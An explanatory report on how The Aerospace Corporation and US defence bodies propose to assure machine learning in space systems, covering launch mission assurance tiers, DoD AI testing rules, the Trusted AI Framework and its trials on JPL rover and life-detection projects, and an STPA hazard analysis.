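# The Aerospace Corporation's research on assuring machine learning in space systems

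## How the Space Force assures its satellites, and why machine learning is hard to fit in

The Aerospace Corporation is an American nonprofit whose engineers advise the US Space Force on whether its satellites and rockets will work. It runs a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), an independent body that gives the government long-term technical advice. This is the country's only FFRDC dedicated to space, according to *AFCEA Luncheon* (Nygren, 2026), a talk by the company's vice president for defence space acquisition. Since 2018, the company's engineers have published proposals for deciding when a space mission can rely on software that learns from data.

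The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* lets an FFRDC see government and supplier data beyond what a normal contract allows, including proprietary data. In return, the FFRDC must stay objective, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to its sponsoring agency. The government does not intend it to use that access to compete with private firms. A companion section, *Sponsoring agreements*, bars it from bidding against ordinary companies for federal work and limits each agreement to five years before renewal. An FFRDC can work for other customers within limits, and The Aerospace Corporation (2026) offers commercial space firms testing and analysis, including help with assuring autonomous systems.

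The Aerospace Corporation (2025) describes its role as giving unbiased analysis and recommendations. It is not a regulator. If its engineers find a problem with a satellite's software, a government official, usually the programme manager or someone more senior in acquisition, decides whether to fix the problem, fly with it or wait.

### Mission assurance, as applied to a rocket

In mission assurance, a programme uses engineering reviews, analyses and tests to try to show that a space system will do its job. Much of this work is verification and validation (V&V). Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements, and validation checks that it does what its users need, which it may not do even if it meets every requirement. Engineers can rarely repair a satellite in orbit, so they have to do most of the checking on the ground.

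The National Security Space Launch programme, which buys launches for the military's most critical satellites, is a well-documented example. *NSSL Phase 3 Mission Assurance Framework for NDIA Conference*, by Space Force officers Strizzi and Deavor with colleagues from Aerospace and the contractor ManTech, explains how closely the Space Force will examine each rocket in Phase 3, which covers missions in 2025–2030. Engineers qualify each rocket design once, by analysing its margins, testing it to find its limits and failure modes, and confirming that the factory can build it consistently. Then, for each flight, they compare the actual vehicle with the qualified design, reviewing inspection data, repairs and any part that departs from specification.

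Phase 3 has two lanes. Lane 2 is for missions that must not fail, and they get full mission assurance. Lane 1 is for missions that can tolerate more risk, and new rockets can join it each year. For Lane 1 missions, the government chooses among four tiers of scrutiny. Payload classes run from A, where the owner accepts the least risk, to D, where the owner accepts the most.

| Level | What the government reviews | Scope | Payload class and accepted rocket risk |
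|---|---|---|---|
| Lane 2 | All contractor data and processes, with full independent V&V | All critical flight and ground items | A; low |
| Lane 1, Tier 3 | Contractor data and processes, with independent V&V aimed at elevated risks and anomalies | All critical flight and ground items | B; low to medium |
| Lane 1, Tier 2 | A selection of contractor data and processes | Five rocket subsystems, five ground subsystems, launch-critical ground items | B; low to medium |
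| Lane 1, Tier 1 | A limited part of contractor data and processes | One rocket subsystem, launch-critical ground items | C or D; medium or high |
| Lane 1, Tier 0 | Public safety only | Nothing further | C or D; medium or high |

The tiers also differ in how far risks must be reduced. On a Tier 1 mission, a high risk must come down to medium. On Tiers 2 and 3, any risk at medium or above must come down to low-medium. A cheap experimental satellite may fly after the government has checked only that the rocket will not endanger the public, while the review for a Lane 2 payload runs from engine hardware to the winds and the software load on launch day. The launch company supplies the data and the government side reviews them, but Strizzi and colleagues do not say how the tasks are divided among Space Force staff, Aerospace and ManTech.

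In Tiers 1 to 3, reviewers take the qualified design as a baseline and focus on deviations from it. This saves a great deal of labour, but it depends on a stable design and on parts that engineers can inspect one at a time. A long record also helps, and the programme counted 98 successful launches as of January 2023.

### What changes when the software learns

In machine learning, a training procedure works out a program's behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of a programmer writing it. The program is often a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. Reinforcement learning does not use labelled examples. The network acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a score for the result, and training shifts the weights towards actions that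 score well. A network trained this way to command a spacecraft is called a learned controller.

Ordinary flight software is written to meet requirements, such as a rule that the thrusters must not fire while a solar panel is unfolding. An engineer can point to the lines of code that enforce the rule, and a colleague can read and test them. A neural network has no such lines. If it has learned the rule at all, the rule is spread over many weights, and nobody can confirm it by reading them as confidently as they could by reviewing code. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on the operational testing of AI, similarly says that people code the decision logic of a conventional system by hand, while an AI system derives its logic from patterns in its training data.

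Testing cannot easily make up the loss. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take 256^10,000 different values, roughly a 1 followed by 24,000 zeros. Nobody tests conventional flight code on every input either, and many trained networks give the same output each time for the same input. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) therefore draws too sharp a contrast on this point between machine learning and deterministic software. Conventional code does have a structure that helps testers. If it branches at 40 degrees, tests at 39 and 41 can stand in for a great many others. With a network, a tiny change to the input may change the output greatly, and engineers typically have no formal theory for predicting where this will happen.

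Flight history is also less helpful for learned software. A rocket that has flown fifty times gives reviewers confidence in the next one of the same design. Learned software has little such record in space, and retraining can weaken the record it has. Training usually involves randomness, and the Department of Defense manual warns testers that repeated runs on the same data may produce different models. A reviewer who works from deviations would want to know how much the new network differs from the old one, which can't be determined by comparing their weights.

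Performance then depends heavily on the training data. A vision system trained on pictures of satellites in full sunlight may do badly at the edge of the Earth's shadow, and a test set drawn from the same pictures will not reveal the weakness. Engineers call such an unfamiliar case an out-of-distribution input. Conditions also shift after launch, as sensors degrade, and an opponent may craft inputs to deceive the network. Kapusta and colleagues describe how a system with this kind of flaw can pass separate reviews. Security testers check for the usual software weaknesses and a safety board approves the mechanical parts, but neither group notices that a doctored sensor feed could make the machine move dangerously.

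### A service in a hurry

The Space Force has to deal with this while trying to buy and launch faster. Strizzi and colleagues describe a shift from about ten launches a year to more than a hundred, most of them for commercial customers. In response, mission assurance specialists have been rethinking their practices. The Aerospace Corporation's *Agile Mission Assurance* lists a series of workshops that respond to the demand to move faster and accept more risk. The series began in Albuquerque in October 2022, and the last two workshops were at NASA's Ames Research Center on 13–14 November 2024 and in El Segundo, California, on 21–22 January 2026. It is unclear whether those two dealt with AI. Aerospace's page gives no conclusions from either, and Geye's (2026) *Strategic Foresight Primer for the 2026 Agile Mission Assurance Workshop* teaches a vocabulary for thinking about alternative futures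 and does not mention AI. Moving fast has also left problems to fix. Nygren shows a list of fiscal 2026 priorities from the Air Force's space acquisition office, which include addressing "technical debt from rapid programs", meaning shortcuts that must be repaired later.

The Space Force was wary of AI at first. In September 2023 it paused its staff's use of web-based generative AI tools, such as chatbots, over data security concerns. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Force publishes Data, AI strategic action plan* (2024) announced the service's first data and AI action plan in May 2024. The U.S. Space Force's *Data & Artificial Intelligence FY 2025 Strategic Action Plan* (2025) followed, setting tasks with deadlines. By the end of September 2025, every organisation was to register its AI uses in a central database, and Space Systems Command, which buys the satellites, was to identify a standard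 benchmark for language models in space operations. Most of the other tasks concern committees, training and data sharing. None of the tasks establishes how much evidence an AI component needs before it flies.

The Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, put more emphasis on speed in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of April 2026. Testers are to produce "sufficient evidence for a rapid fielding decision, not an exhaustive checklist". They should still match their rigour to the risk of the mission, and the department says it will obey the law. But it will challenge any older requirement that has no basis in statute and adds no direct value for the warfighter, and a Barrier Removal Board higher up in the Defense Department can waive non-statutory requirements. The launch tiers also trade evidence against risk, but they specify what reviewers stop examining at each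 level, which the strategy does not do for AI.

### Which testing rules bind a programme

CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, divides the department's testing documents into instructions and manuals, which set out what programmes must do, and guidebooks, which explain how they might do it.

The main binding text for AI is DoD Manual 5000.101, in force since 9 December 2024 and issued under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). It governs operational testing, which checks whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions, and live fire testing, which assesses survivability and lethality. The programme manager must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, plan how to keep the model up to date, and set the criteria that will trigger new tests once the system is fielded.

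The manual also separates four sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and tune the training with a second, drawn from the same population. They share a third with the testers to measure the finished model. The fourth stays hidden from the developers and must include both familiar and unfamiliar cases, so it has some chance of catching the case of the satellite in shadow.

On the manual's first page of rules, the Department of Defense excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. Much of the manual therefore does not apply to spacecraft control. It covers a network trained on labelled telescope images to spot debris, but as issued it does not cover learned controllers, the kind that Aerospace's 2026 test sequence is meant to test.

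Two Department of Defense guidebooks cover developmental testing, which engineers do while a system is still being developed. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out in February, and a guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) followed in September. Both guidebooks are advisory. The Space Force action plan and the Air Force strategy do direct their own organisations, but neither sets a test that a satellite's software must pass.

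Even the binding manual may not be strictly enforced. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut nearly 100 civilian posts at the Pentagon's operational test office in 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO, the audit agency of Congress, concluded that the office will struggle to oversee testing effectively if the staff shortage continues, although the same reorganisation gave it a new area for space and strategic warfare. In October, Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that a congressional watchdog had found that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. Because the manual is not a statute, the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive parts of it, but not the operational testing laws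 behind it.

### The assurance process of April 2025

Kapusta and colleagues propose a procedure that does not depend on how the software learned. They work at the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs several other FFRDCs. Their central idea is the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. The top claim is always that the system, used within its defined scope, will achieve what its owners intend without unacceptable risk for as long as it is in service. A hypothetical network that estimates a docking target's position from camera images can illustrate the procedure's three phases.

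To prepare, the team first opens an assurance plan, describes the mission's need and documents the system, including foreseeable misuse. It also records the AI's model and data, how people interact with the AI, and who is accountable. It then breaks the top claim into smaller ones, such as that the position error stays below a stated limit in all the lighting conditions the mission will encounter. It decides what evidence would support these claims and how reviewers will accept it. Finally, it adds roles, schedules and resources to the plan and records how it will monitor the system in use.

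To establish assurance, the team repeats a cycle of planning an assessment, carrying it out, analysing the results and making improvements. If the docking network fails in shadow, for example, the team might retrain it with darker images or narrow the defined scope to sunlit approaches. The team then checks that it made each improvement correctly and that the improvement fixed the problem. Reviewers examine the assurance case, and the designated stakeholders either accept it or have the team repeat the process.

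Maintaining assurance lasts as long as the system operates:

- Operators monitor its performance and watch for drift in its inputs.
- The team collects and reviews other information, such as user feedback, failures and new regulations.
- It controls versions and modifications, retraining included, and keeps stakeholders informed.
- It reassesses the system at regular intervals, after major changes and when an unexpected risk appears.
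- It deals with new risks and incidents, keeps the plan itself current, and performs any other task in the plan, such as operator training.

This process handles a changing baseline better than it handles the shortage of test coverage. A retrained network goes back for assessment instead of being treated as the old one. But the process doesn't specify a test method, performance level or acceptable risk, so each programme has to set its own. The process is a non-binding proposal. Kapusta and colleagues intend it to add to existing safety, security and test reviews without replacing any, and they accept that programmes need more detail before they can apply it.

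Aerospace's Trusted AI Framework also appears to be advisory. Nygren lists a trusted AI framework for space applications on a slide marked as internal investment, along with a plan to extend the company's mission assurance expertise to AI. Neither the Space Force's 2025 action plan nor the 2026 Air Force strategy mentions Aerospace. No public Space Force instruction or contract requiring a programme to follow the framework has been found, though a non-public contract could require it. Otherwise, programme managers decide whether to follow it.

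## The Trusted AI Framework, 2018 to 2021

Aerospace's engineers began with systems that change after they enter service. The corporation's 2018 policy paper, *Assuring Operations of Autonomous Systems*, deals with networks of satellites, vehicles and software that can upgrade themselves without human help. Operators usually monitor complex systems by comparing readings with fixed limits or past trends. Aerospace argued that this method would start to fail as autonomy grows, because a system may change its behaviour gradually or compensate for an internal fault, sometimes wrongly. One faulty part can then pass bad data to the rest.

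The company gave two hypothetical cases. In one, a weather satellite's instrument starts to give wrong readings during a storm. The readings look normal on their own and disagree only with those of other instruments, so a forecasting program accepts them and fails to issue a warning. In the other, attackers alter the training data of a missile-warning system, which then classifies real launches as false alarms. To detect such tampering, operators could periodically test the system on inputs for which they already know the right answer.

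The proposed remedy was continual health monitoring. Monitoring tools would warn operators of odd behaviour, assess how it might affect the rest of the network, look for the root cause and limit the damage, for example by cutting out bad data or switching to a backup. They would have to work in real time and largely on their own, since people cannot keep up with the data. Aerospace already had such a tool, Satellite as a Sensor, which learns what normal operation looks like from the measurements a spacecraft sends to the ground and flags departures from it.

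The company also wrote that space systems frequently need success rates of at least 99.999 percent, while some commercial uses of AI get by with around 85 to 95 percent of what a person can manage. It did not explain whether the 99.999 percent figure refers to decisions, hours or missions. If it refers to decisions, a tester would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a system meets it. Few missions could collect that many in orbit, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulation.

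The company found very few policies or regulations for autonomous systems, in the United States or elsewhere. It recommended that government and industry jointly develop common standards, but left open whether monitoring should be built into a system or done by an independent body. It argued, less convincingly, that humans bear no responsibility for decisions an AI reaches through reinforcement learning, because the AI's creators could not foresee them. A developer who releases a system known to behave unpredictably can surely foresee some harm, and the company itself noted that tort law penalises developers when their AI goes wrong.

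Birk and Marley's *Framework for Trusted Operations of Autonomous Systems* (2019), a briefing from the following February, distinguished "AI for mission assurance" from "mission assurance for AI." The first means using learned software to check a space system, for example by searching for anomalies in the data before a launch. The second means checking the learned software itself. All four Aerospace use cases in the briefing are of the first kind, such as checking a launch or a constellation of communications satellites. In practice the first leads to the second, because reviewers who rely on a learned anomaly detector need some reason to think it won't miss a fault.

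Birk and Marley passed on cautious advice from two colleagues, which included using AI only to suggest results that traditional analysis can confirm or refute. They also reported a need for a test range, meaning a facility, network or simulated environment where engineers could carry out V&V on AI. They described trust as more psychological and qualitative than numerical.

### A definition and a risk cube

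The Trusted AI Framework is an attempt to make trust measurable. Aerospace first issued it in April 2020, after surveying work in government, industry and universities. Slingerland and Perry's public technical report, *A Framework for Trusted Artificial Intelligence in High-Consequence Environments* (2021), came out in May 2021. Their companion paper, *A Framework for Developing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, explains the same practices to policymakers. On 19 August, The Aerospace Corporation (2021) sent both documents to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had asked for ideas for its AI risk management framework. The company called extending its mission assurance work to AI-enabled space systems "a natural evolution".

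Slingerland and Perry define trusted AI as having "actionable confidence" that an algorithm meets its users' objectives, properly and understandably, over the system's lifetime. "Actionable" presumably means that a programme manager can base a decision on that confidence. The definition covers the whole lifetime, so a good test result before launch is not enough to meet it.

In the framework, the amount of trust a system needs depends on the risk to mission integrity. This risk is drawn as a cube whose three axes are the criticality of the function to the mission, the complexity of the algorithm and the level of autonomy. To give our own example, a small model that sorts cloudy pictures for an analyst on the ground would be low on all three axes. A large network that steers one satellite past another without human supervision would be high on all three and need far more evidence.

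The cube is less specific than the Space Force's launch tiers. It has no scale on any axis and no rule for combining the axes, so two teams could place the same system in different spots, and neither could tell from the placement which tests to run.

### Specifying the task and the data

The framework sorts its practices into three threads, which follow the life of a project. The first begins before training, with a precise statement of the task. Slingerland and Perry describe a satellite whose neural network has to maximise the number of images it collects. Its developers wanted it to account for the priority of each image but left that out of the objective, so it neglects targets far from where the satellite is already pointing.

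An objective specification should therefore define what the user wants and what the AI actually optimises, precisely enough for engineers to measure how well the two agree. It should also set the expected performance. In the policy paper, the specification also includes known failure modes and the states the system must never enter.

A data specification records how the team collected, sampled and prepared the data. In the report's example, developers labelled only cloudless pictures for a remote-sensing model, which then performed well only on such pictures. The specification should also distinguish routine inputs from exceptional ones. Developers need this distinction when testing the model, as do operators when monitoring it in service.

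### Six attributes of trust

The second thread consists of attributes of trust, the properties that developers should measure. The report's examples for confidence and fairness clearly involve satellites, but its example for familiarity comes from a naval combat system.

| Attribute | Definition | Example | Suggested measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Consistency of predictions for inputs in the routine range | A model trained on biased or too uniform data behaves erratically on operational data | Performance under natural disturbances and on unfamiliar data, using Google's Robustness Metrics |
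| Confidence and uncertainty | Confidence that matches performance, and an ability to recognise exceptional inputs | A model that learned to identify aircraft makers from satellite images of North American airports should be less sure about rare makers elsewhere | Expected calibration error, reliability diagrams, prediction intervals, out-of-distribution tests |
| Adversarial robustness | Consistency of outputs when inputs are deliberately misleading | A confusing surface texture makes a target-recognition model misidentify or miss an object | Trial attacks with tools such as IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox |
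| Interpretability | How well a user can understand and agree with the explanation of an output | A detector labels an object as a foe, and a clear explanation gives the user confidence to allow an attack | Agreement between user and algorithm, divided by the time needed to label an input |
| Familiarity | How often a user can accurately and confidently predict what the AI will do | Operators keep the Aegis combat system running and compare its outputs with their own decisions | Agreement between users and an AI whose outputs do not yet take effect |
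| Fairness | The amount of bias that may affect predictions or actions towards a subgroup | A satellite acts aggressively towards a foreign object because its training data treated all foreign objects as hostile | Comparison of results across subgroups, using tools such as Microsoft's Fairlearn |

The entry for stability is slightly inconsistent, because its definition covers routine inputs but one of the suggested measurements tests a model on out-of-distribution inputs. More practically, the policy paper suggests giving an independent group the data, the specification and the expected results to see whether it can reproduce those results.

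The report lists several techniques that estimate a network's uncertainty by measuring how much its predictions vary or how much several networks' predictions differ. In Monte Carlo dropout, engineers run the same input through a network many times while switching off random parts of it. If the outputs vary widely, the network's uncertainty is high. A deep ensemble instead compares the outputs of several separately trained networks. Both techniques can miss errors, because all the runs or networks can produce the same wrong output.

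The suggested measurement of interpretability rewards quick agreement between a person and an algorithm, but a persuasive explanation can lead a person to agree quickly with a wrong answer. In the report's example, the explanation makes a user willing to let the system engage a target. A sensible test would include cases in which the algorithm is wrong and count how often users notice.

Familiarity is easier to put into practice. In "shadow mode", the AI receives real inputs and its outputs are recorded, but a person or an older system stays in charge. Operators can learn where the AI does well at little risk to the mission. However, shadow mode would provide only part of the testing a learned controller needs, because the controller's commands would never move the spacecraft and so would never affect its later inputs.

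Most of the suggested fairness tools were designed with groups of people in mind. Developers can use them to test whether a satellite reacts differently to foreign spacecraft, but not to determine how differently it should react. A military operator may consider nationality relevant to a threat assessment, so someone has to decide how much weight to give it, preferably in the objective specification.

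### A calibration example

Slingerland and Perry name expected calibration error as a measurement but give no formula. The usual method is to sort a model's predictions into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, meaning the share of its predictions that are correct:

Expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of predictions) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

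Suppose engineers test a satellite-recognition network on 1,000 pictures. It makes 600 predictions with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 90 percent of them right. It makes the other 400 with a confidence of 0.70 and gets half right. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11, so the network's confidence is off by 11 percentage points on average.

The average ignores the direction of each gap, so a network that was underconfident by the same amounts would get the same score. A low score also does not guarantee useful confidence values. This network is right 74 percent of the time overall, so if it attached a confidence of 0.74 to every answer, its score would be zero, but an operator could not tell which answers were more likely to be right.

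The score also describes only the pictures in the test. If they all show satellites in sunlight, a score of 0.11 gives no information about satellites in shadow, where the network might be 95 percent confident but right only 30 percent of the time. Adding a few shadow pictures may not reveal this problem. Adding 100 of them to the original 1,000 would raise the error only to about 0.16, because it averages their 65-point gap with the much smaller gaps on the other pictures.

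Engineers should therefore report results for unfamiliar conditions separately. They also need a way to recognise an out-of-distribution input in flight. The report lists one candidate, an auto-encoder, which is a network that learns to compress and rebuild familiar inputs. If it rebuilds a new input badly, the input is probably unlike the training data.

### Monitoring and control after deployment

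The third thread, monitoring, addresses the 2018 paper's concern that a system may drift after it enters service. It consists of regular, automated checks for falling performance, inputs that violate the data specification, random failures and unforeseen effects on the surroundings. If the system no longer meets the standard, the team returns to the first thread and updates or replaces the model.

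Operators need the correct answers to calculate accuracy, but the policy paper acknowledges that these may be unavailable after deployment. The report suggests tracking confidence and uncertainty to decide when to retrain. This works if confidence falls as conditions become unfamiliar, but a network that stays 95 percent confident in shadow would not trigger an alarm. Comparing the inputs with the data specification is a useful second check because it does not depend on the network's confidence.

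Control means being able to interrupt the AI without disrupting other systems that depend on it. In the report's example, a rule-based system stops an automated spacecraft from manoeuvring further as it approaches another. Runtime assurance (RTA) is the engineering term for a separate safety function that overrides a controller in this way.

Stopping is not always safe in orbit, however. A spacecraft that cancels its next manoeuvre coasts along its current path, which may lead to a collision. The safety function may need to command an escape manoeuvre instead, and engineers must work out in advance when there is still time for one. Slingerland and Perry's suggestions include best practices for setting control limits and an Aerospace project on a deterministic backup controller, but they give no details of either.

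### The SceptreML illustration

Slingerland and Perry illustrate all three threads with one example, SceptreML, an Aerospace project to detect signs of cyberattacks on spacecraft or ground systems. The tool, then still in development, alerted a user when it found anomalous activity. The main design question was whether the alerts would help operators or get in their way. People who receive too many false alarms may ignore the tool or turn it off.

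The objective is to raise an alert only for events that matter. The team needs examples of routine and exceptional network traffic, including seasonal changes, and must keep new training data separate from evaluation data. To measure uncertainty, it needs to quantify how much new traffic differs from the traffic the detector was trained on. Users also need to learn when to discount an alert, for instance during scheduled maintenance, when unusual traffic is expected.

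If the detector adjusts its thresholds as traffic changes, a patient attacker can inject traffic that gradually shifts the pattern until an attack looks normal. Yet Slingerland and Perry also suggest regular retraining to cope with changing network conditions, so the team would have to check new data for tampering before training on it and keep an older version of the detector for comparison.

After deployment, the team could start by counting alerts, since a change in the number may mean that the detector is out of date. Switching off a tool that only issues alerts should do little harm, unless other software uses those alerts. Slingerland and Perry state that nobody had yet implemented the framework on SceptreML. The example illustrates the threads, but it provides no evidence that following them improves a detector.

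### Measurements without pass marks

Slingerland and Perry's framework goes further than a list of principles because it names tools and measurements. Dorton and Stanley (2024), in *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, point out that a software team would hardly know what to do differently if told to make an AI "fair and governable". But Dorton and Stanley, who work at MITRE, started from incidents in which people gained or lost trust in AI, and so found needs that are easy to miss without studying how people use it. One user complained that a new version of a tool had removed the raw data, where people used to spot faint signals that the AI had missed. An analyst using SceptreML might well want the raw data too.

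More importantly, the report sets no pass marks. A team can follow it, calculate a calibration error of 0.11 and still not know whether the model is good enough to fly. Outsiders will also struggle to repeat some of the work, because a data quality checklist written with MITRE is unpublished and a guide to one of the adversarial testing tools has limited distribution. Several other suggestions give only the titles of internal Aerospace projects, without results.

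Slingerland and Perry call the framework "a starting point" for writing procedures and say they wrote it for general use. The policy paper adds that no single framework can capture every aspect of trust, and that some of the concepts were not yet mature enough for deployment. This is a fair answer on thresholds, because a picture sorter and a docking system should not have to meet the same ones. It is less convincing on the risk cube, where even a rough scale would have helped teams decide how strict to be. The tailoring came later, and *Adapting a Trusted AI Framework to Space Mission Autonomy* reports that work on two projects at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory led to considerable updates.

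Tate (2021), of the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, argues in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* that developers cannot build trust into a system through design and testing alone, because the people who must trust it have different needs. A commander needs enough evidence to authorise its use, while an operator needs to learn when to rely on it. Tate does not discuss Aerospace's framework, and the criticism applies to it only partly, because familiarity concerns operators. But Slingerland and Perry do not specify who must accept each measurement or how to combine the results into a decision. An assurance case, which Tate recommends, could supply that structure and use the framework's measurements as evidence.

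Europe's space standards body, ECSS, has been a little more willing to give numbers. As a rule of thumb, its *Machine learning handbook* (2024) advises developers to look for an F1 score above 0.9 and discard models below 0.8. The F1 score combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of real events that raise an alarm). A detector with precision and recall of 0.91 would score above 0.9 but still miss about one event in eleven, so ECSS says the acceptable level depends heavily on the application and how critical it is. The handbook gives no limit for calibration error and excludes the most critical class of software.

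The handbook is also guidance, but it is more concrete about what to do when a model fails. Developers list the ways each function could go wrong and trace the consequences. They can then put the model in a "safety cage" of conventional checks. In one example, a network estimates the distance to another spacecraft from camera images. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, calculates the range of plausible distances. If the network's estimate is outside that range, the spacecraft can switch to other sensors or move away.

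ECSS advises developers not to "mitigate ML with more ML", since a learned safeguard may introduce its own failures. Aerospace's Satellite as a Sensor is a learned monitor. It could still help spot subtle anomalies, but under the European advice a spacecraft with a learned controller would also need a conventional safeguard.

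## Trying the framework on real projects, 2022 to 2026

When Slingerland and Perry published the framework, nobody had yet applied it to the tool they used as their main example. For real examples of space autonomy, Aerospace turned to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), a research centre that the California Institute of Technology manages for NASA. *Space Applications of a Trusted AI Framework* (Mandrake, Doran and colleagues, 2022) reports on two JPL projects, one for Mars rovers and one for finding life on icy moons. Slingerland and Perry were co-authors, so the trial was not independent.

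### A rover and a search for life

The rover project was called Machine learning-based Analytics for Automated Rover Systems, or MAARS. A Mars rover collects more data than it can send to Earth, so it may drive past something important without anybody noticing. JPL's *Machine learning-based Analytics for Autonomous Rover Systems (MAARS)* describes plans for "Drive-By Science", which would judge the data's scientific value on board the rover, and for a navigation system that would let rovers with little energy drive further. In *MAARS*, Ono, Atha and colleagues (2020) demonstrated a version in which software on the rover captions its pictures. Scientists can then search the pictures by keyword, or by similarity to another picture, and have the rover send only the matches.

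In the demonstration, a test rover named Athena drove itself about 500 metres on Earth. One of its programs, a neural network, sorted terrain into soil, bedrock, sand and big rocks, because a map of shapes alone does not show where a rover might sink. Ono and colleagues trained the network on about 100,000 labels from volunteers and checked it against about 1,000 labels from JPL experts. It was right 91.3 percent of the time overall but recognised only 13 percent of big rocks and mistook most of the others for bedrock. It also mistook about one sand sample in eight for bedrock. Mistaking sand for bedrock may be more dangerous, because a rover's stereo cameras can detect a large rock by its shape, while sand and bedrock can be equally flat. The network would have met a specification whose only requirement was 90 percent overall accuracy. These results predate the work with Aerospace, but they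 illustrate why a team should set a separate limit for each dangerous mistake.

The other project, the Ocean Worlds Life Surveyor (OWLS), is a suite of eight instruments for detecting life in liquid samples from icy moons. JPL (2022) reported a field test at Mono Lake in California. According to JPL's *Onboard Science Autonomy*, the instruments can collect thousands of times more data than a spacecraft could transmit from the outer planets. The onboard software therefore shrinks the data by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 and ranks it by expected scientific value. For example, it can reduce a microscope video to a single picture whose colours show when each pixel changed most, which helps scientists tell a swimming organism from drifting debris. *Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures* (2023) describes one program that looks for lifelike motion and another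 that identifies cells by their fluorescence.

A mistake by OWLS could compromise the scientific results, though it would probably not damage the spacecraft. If the software ranks a microbe below debris, the scientists may never see the microbe. They can request different data or change the selection method, but they would first need a reason to suspect that something was missing.

### How the trial changed the framework

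To find out what people need before they trust such software, Mandrake and colleagues interviewed a variety of JPL staff who develop autonomous systems. Developers are a sensible place to start, although they may have different concerns from the people who operate a mission or use its data.

The trial identified two further groups with a stake in the system, according to Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*. These are the mission's science team and the wider scientific community, which will use the data. Even if the mission team trusts the software, outside scientists will examine any claim of a discovery sceptically, and they need to know that the software has not biased the data.

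*Adapting a Trusted AI Framework to Space Mission Autonomy*, the companion paper, tailors the framework's threads to space exploration. It also estimates how much trust a system needs from how critical the mission is and who the key stakeholders are. The risk cube in the 2021 report also used criticality but did not consider stakeholders. Adding them partly addresses Tate's point that a commander and an operator need different evidence.

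The abstracts of the two JPL papers report lessons and revisions, but they do not report any improvement in either system's performance or compare either project with one that did not use the framework. The trial is therefore evidence that engineers can apply the framework to real space software and learn from it, but not that the software became safer.

A programme would use the tailored framework from the proposal onwards, since its intended readers include reviewers of mission proposals. The Aerospace Corporation had already recommended combining the original with work that programmes do anyway, such as defining requirements, writing test plans and studying users. *Using Human Machine Teaming to Accelerate Operational Trust in Mission Autonomy* (2023), a briefing for the Pentagon's research and engineering office, proposed making the original framework part of the design process for autonomous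 systems, with human users involved from the start.

### Finding hazards with STPA

Under the framework, developers write down how a system might fail, but they still need a method for identifying those failures. In September 2023, two Aerospace engineers tried System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which finds hazards by examining how control actions can go wrong. It can uncover potential accidents in which every part works as designed but a person or program gives the wrong command or acts on a false assumption.

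Crombie and Byrne (2023), in *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, began with an office tool. Aerospace managers who work with customers write weekly reports, which the tool searches for "enterprise risks", problems that affect several customers at once, such as a shortage of supplies at a launch base. One language model flags paragraphs with a negative tone. Another compares the flagged risks across customers, and if two are at least 65 percent similar, the tool passes them to a person for review.

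STPA has four steps, and the hazard of too many false positives, meaning flags on harmless paragraphs, shows how they connect.

1. **Define the purpose.** The team lists the losses it wants to avoid, the hazards that could cause them, and constraints that would prevent the hazards. Crombie and Byrne listed four losses, including a failure to identify valid enterprise risks, and eight hazards. For false positives, the constraint is a requirement on the false positive rate of the model that judges tone.
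2. **Draw the control loops.** In each loop, a controller acts on a process and receives feedback. Here the controller is the model's developer, who sets criteria for tuning the model, gets the training results back, and compares the achieved false positive rate with the required one. Exit criteria enforce the constraint, because the developer should not finish tuning until the model meets them.
3. **Look for unsafe control actions.** A controller can fail to act, take an action that is itself harmful, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or carry on too long. A developer who ends the tuning while the model still flags too much has stopped too soon.
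4. **Work out how this could happen and how to prevent it.** The developer might believe that the rate is acceptable because the test reports are unlike the ones managers will write later. Crombie and Byrne's mitigations include writing the tuning requirements carefully, checking test data against the system's requirements, and monitoring the reports that go into the model.

A hazard can also lie outside the model. If managers left bad news out of their reports, even a perfect model would find nothing, and a test of its accuracy would not reveal the problem. The proposed safeguard is guidance from the corporate chief engineer's office telling managers to include bad news.

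Crombie and Byrne found 13 control structures, their term for these loops, and proposed over 100 mitigations. They counted 86 loss scenarios in which the controller does nothing unsafe. In 23 of these the control action is not carried out, in 33 it is carried out badly, and the other 30 concern the process under control.

The scenario count for unsafe control actions is less clear. Crombie and Byrne give a total of 69, but the groups they list add up to 83: 39 scenarios from the controller or its inputs, 19 from the controller's false beliefs and 25 from poor feedback. Some scenarios may belong to two groups, but the slides do not explain the difference. Neither total measures danger. The 39, for instance, are three standard scenarios for each of the 13 control structures.

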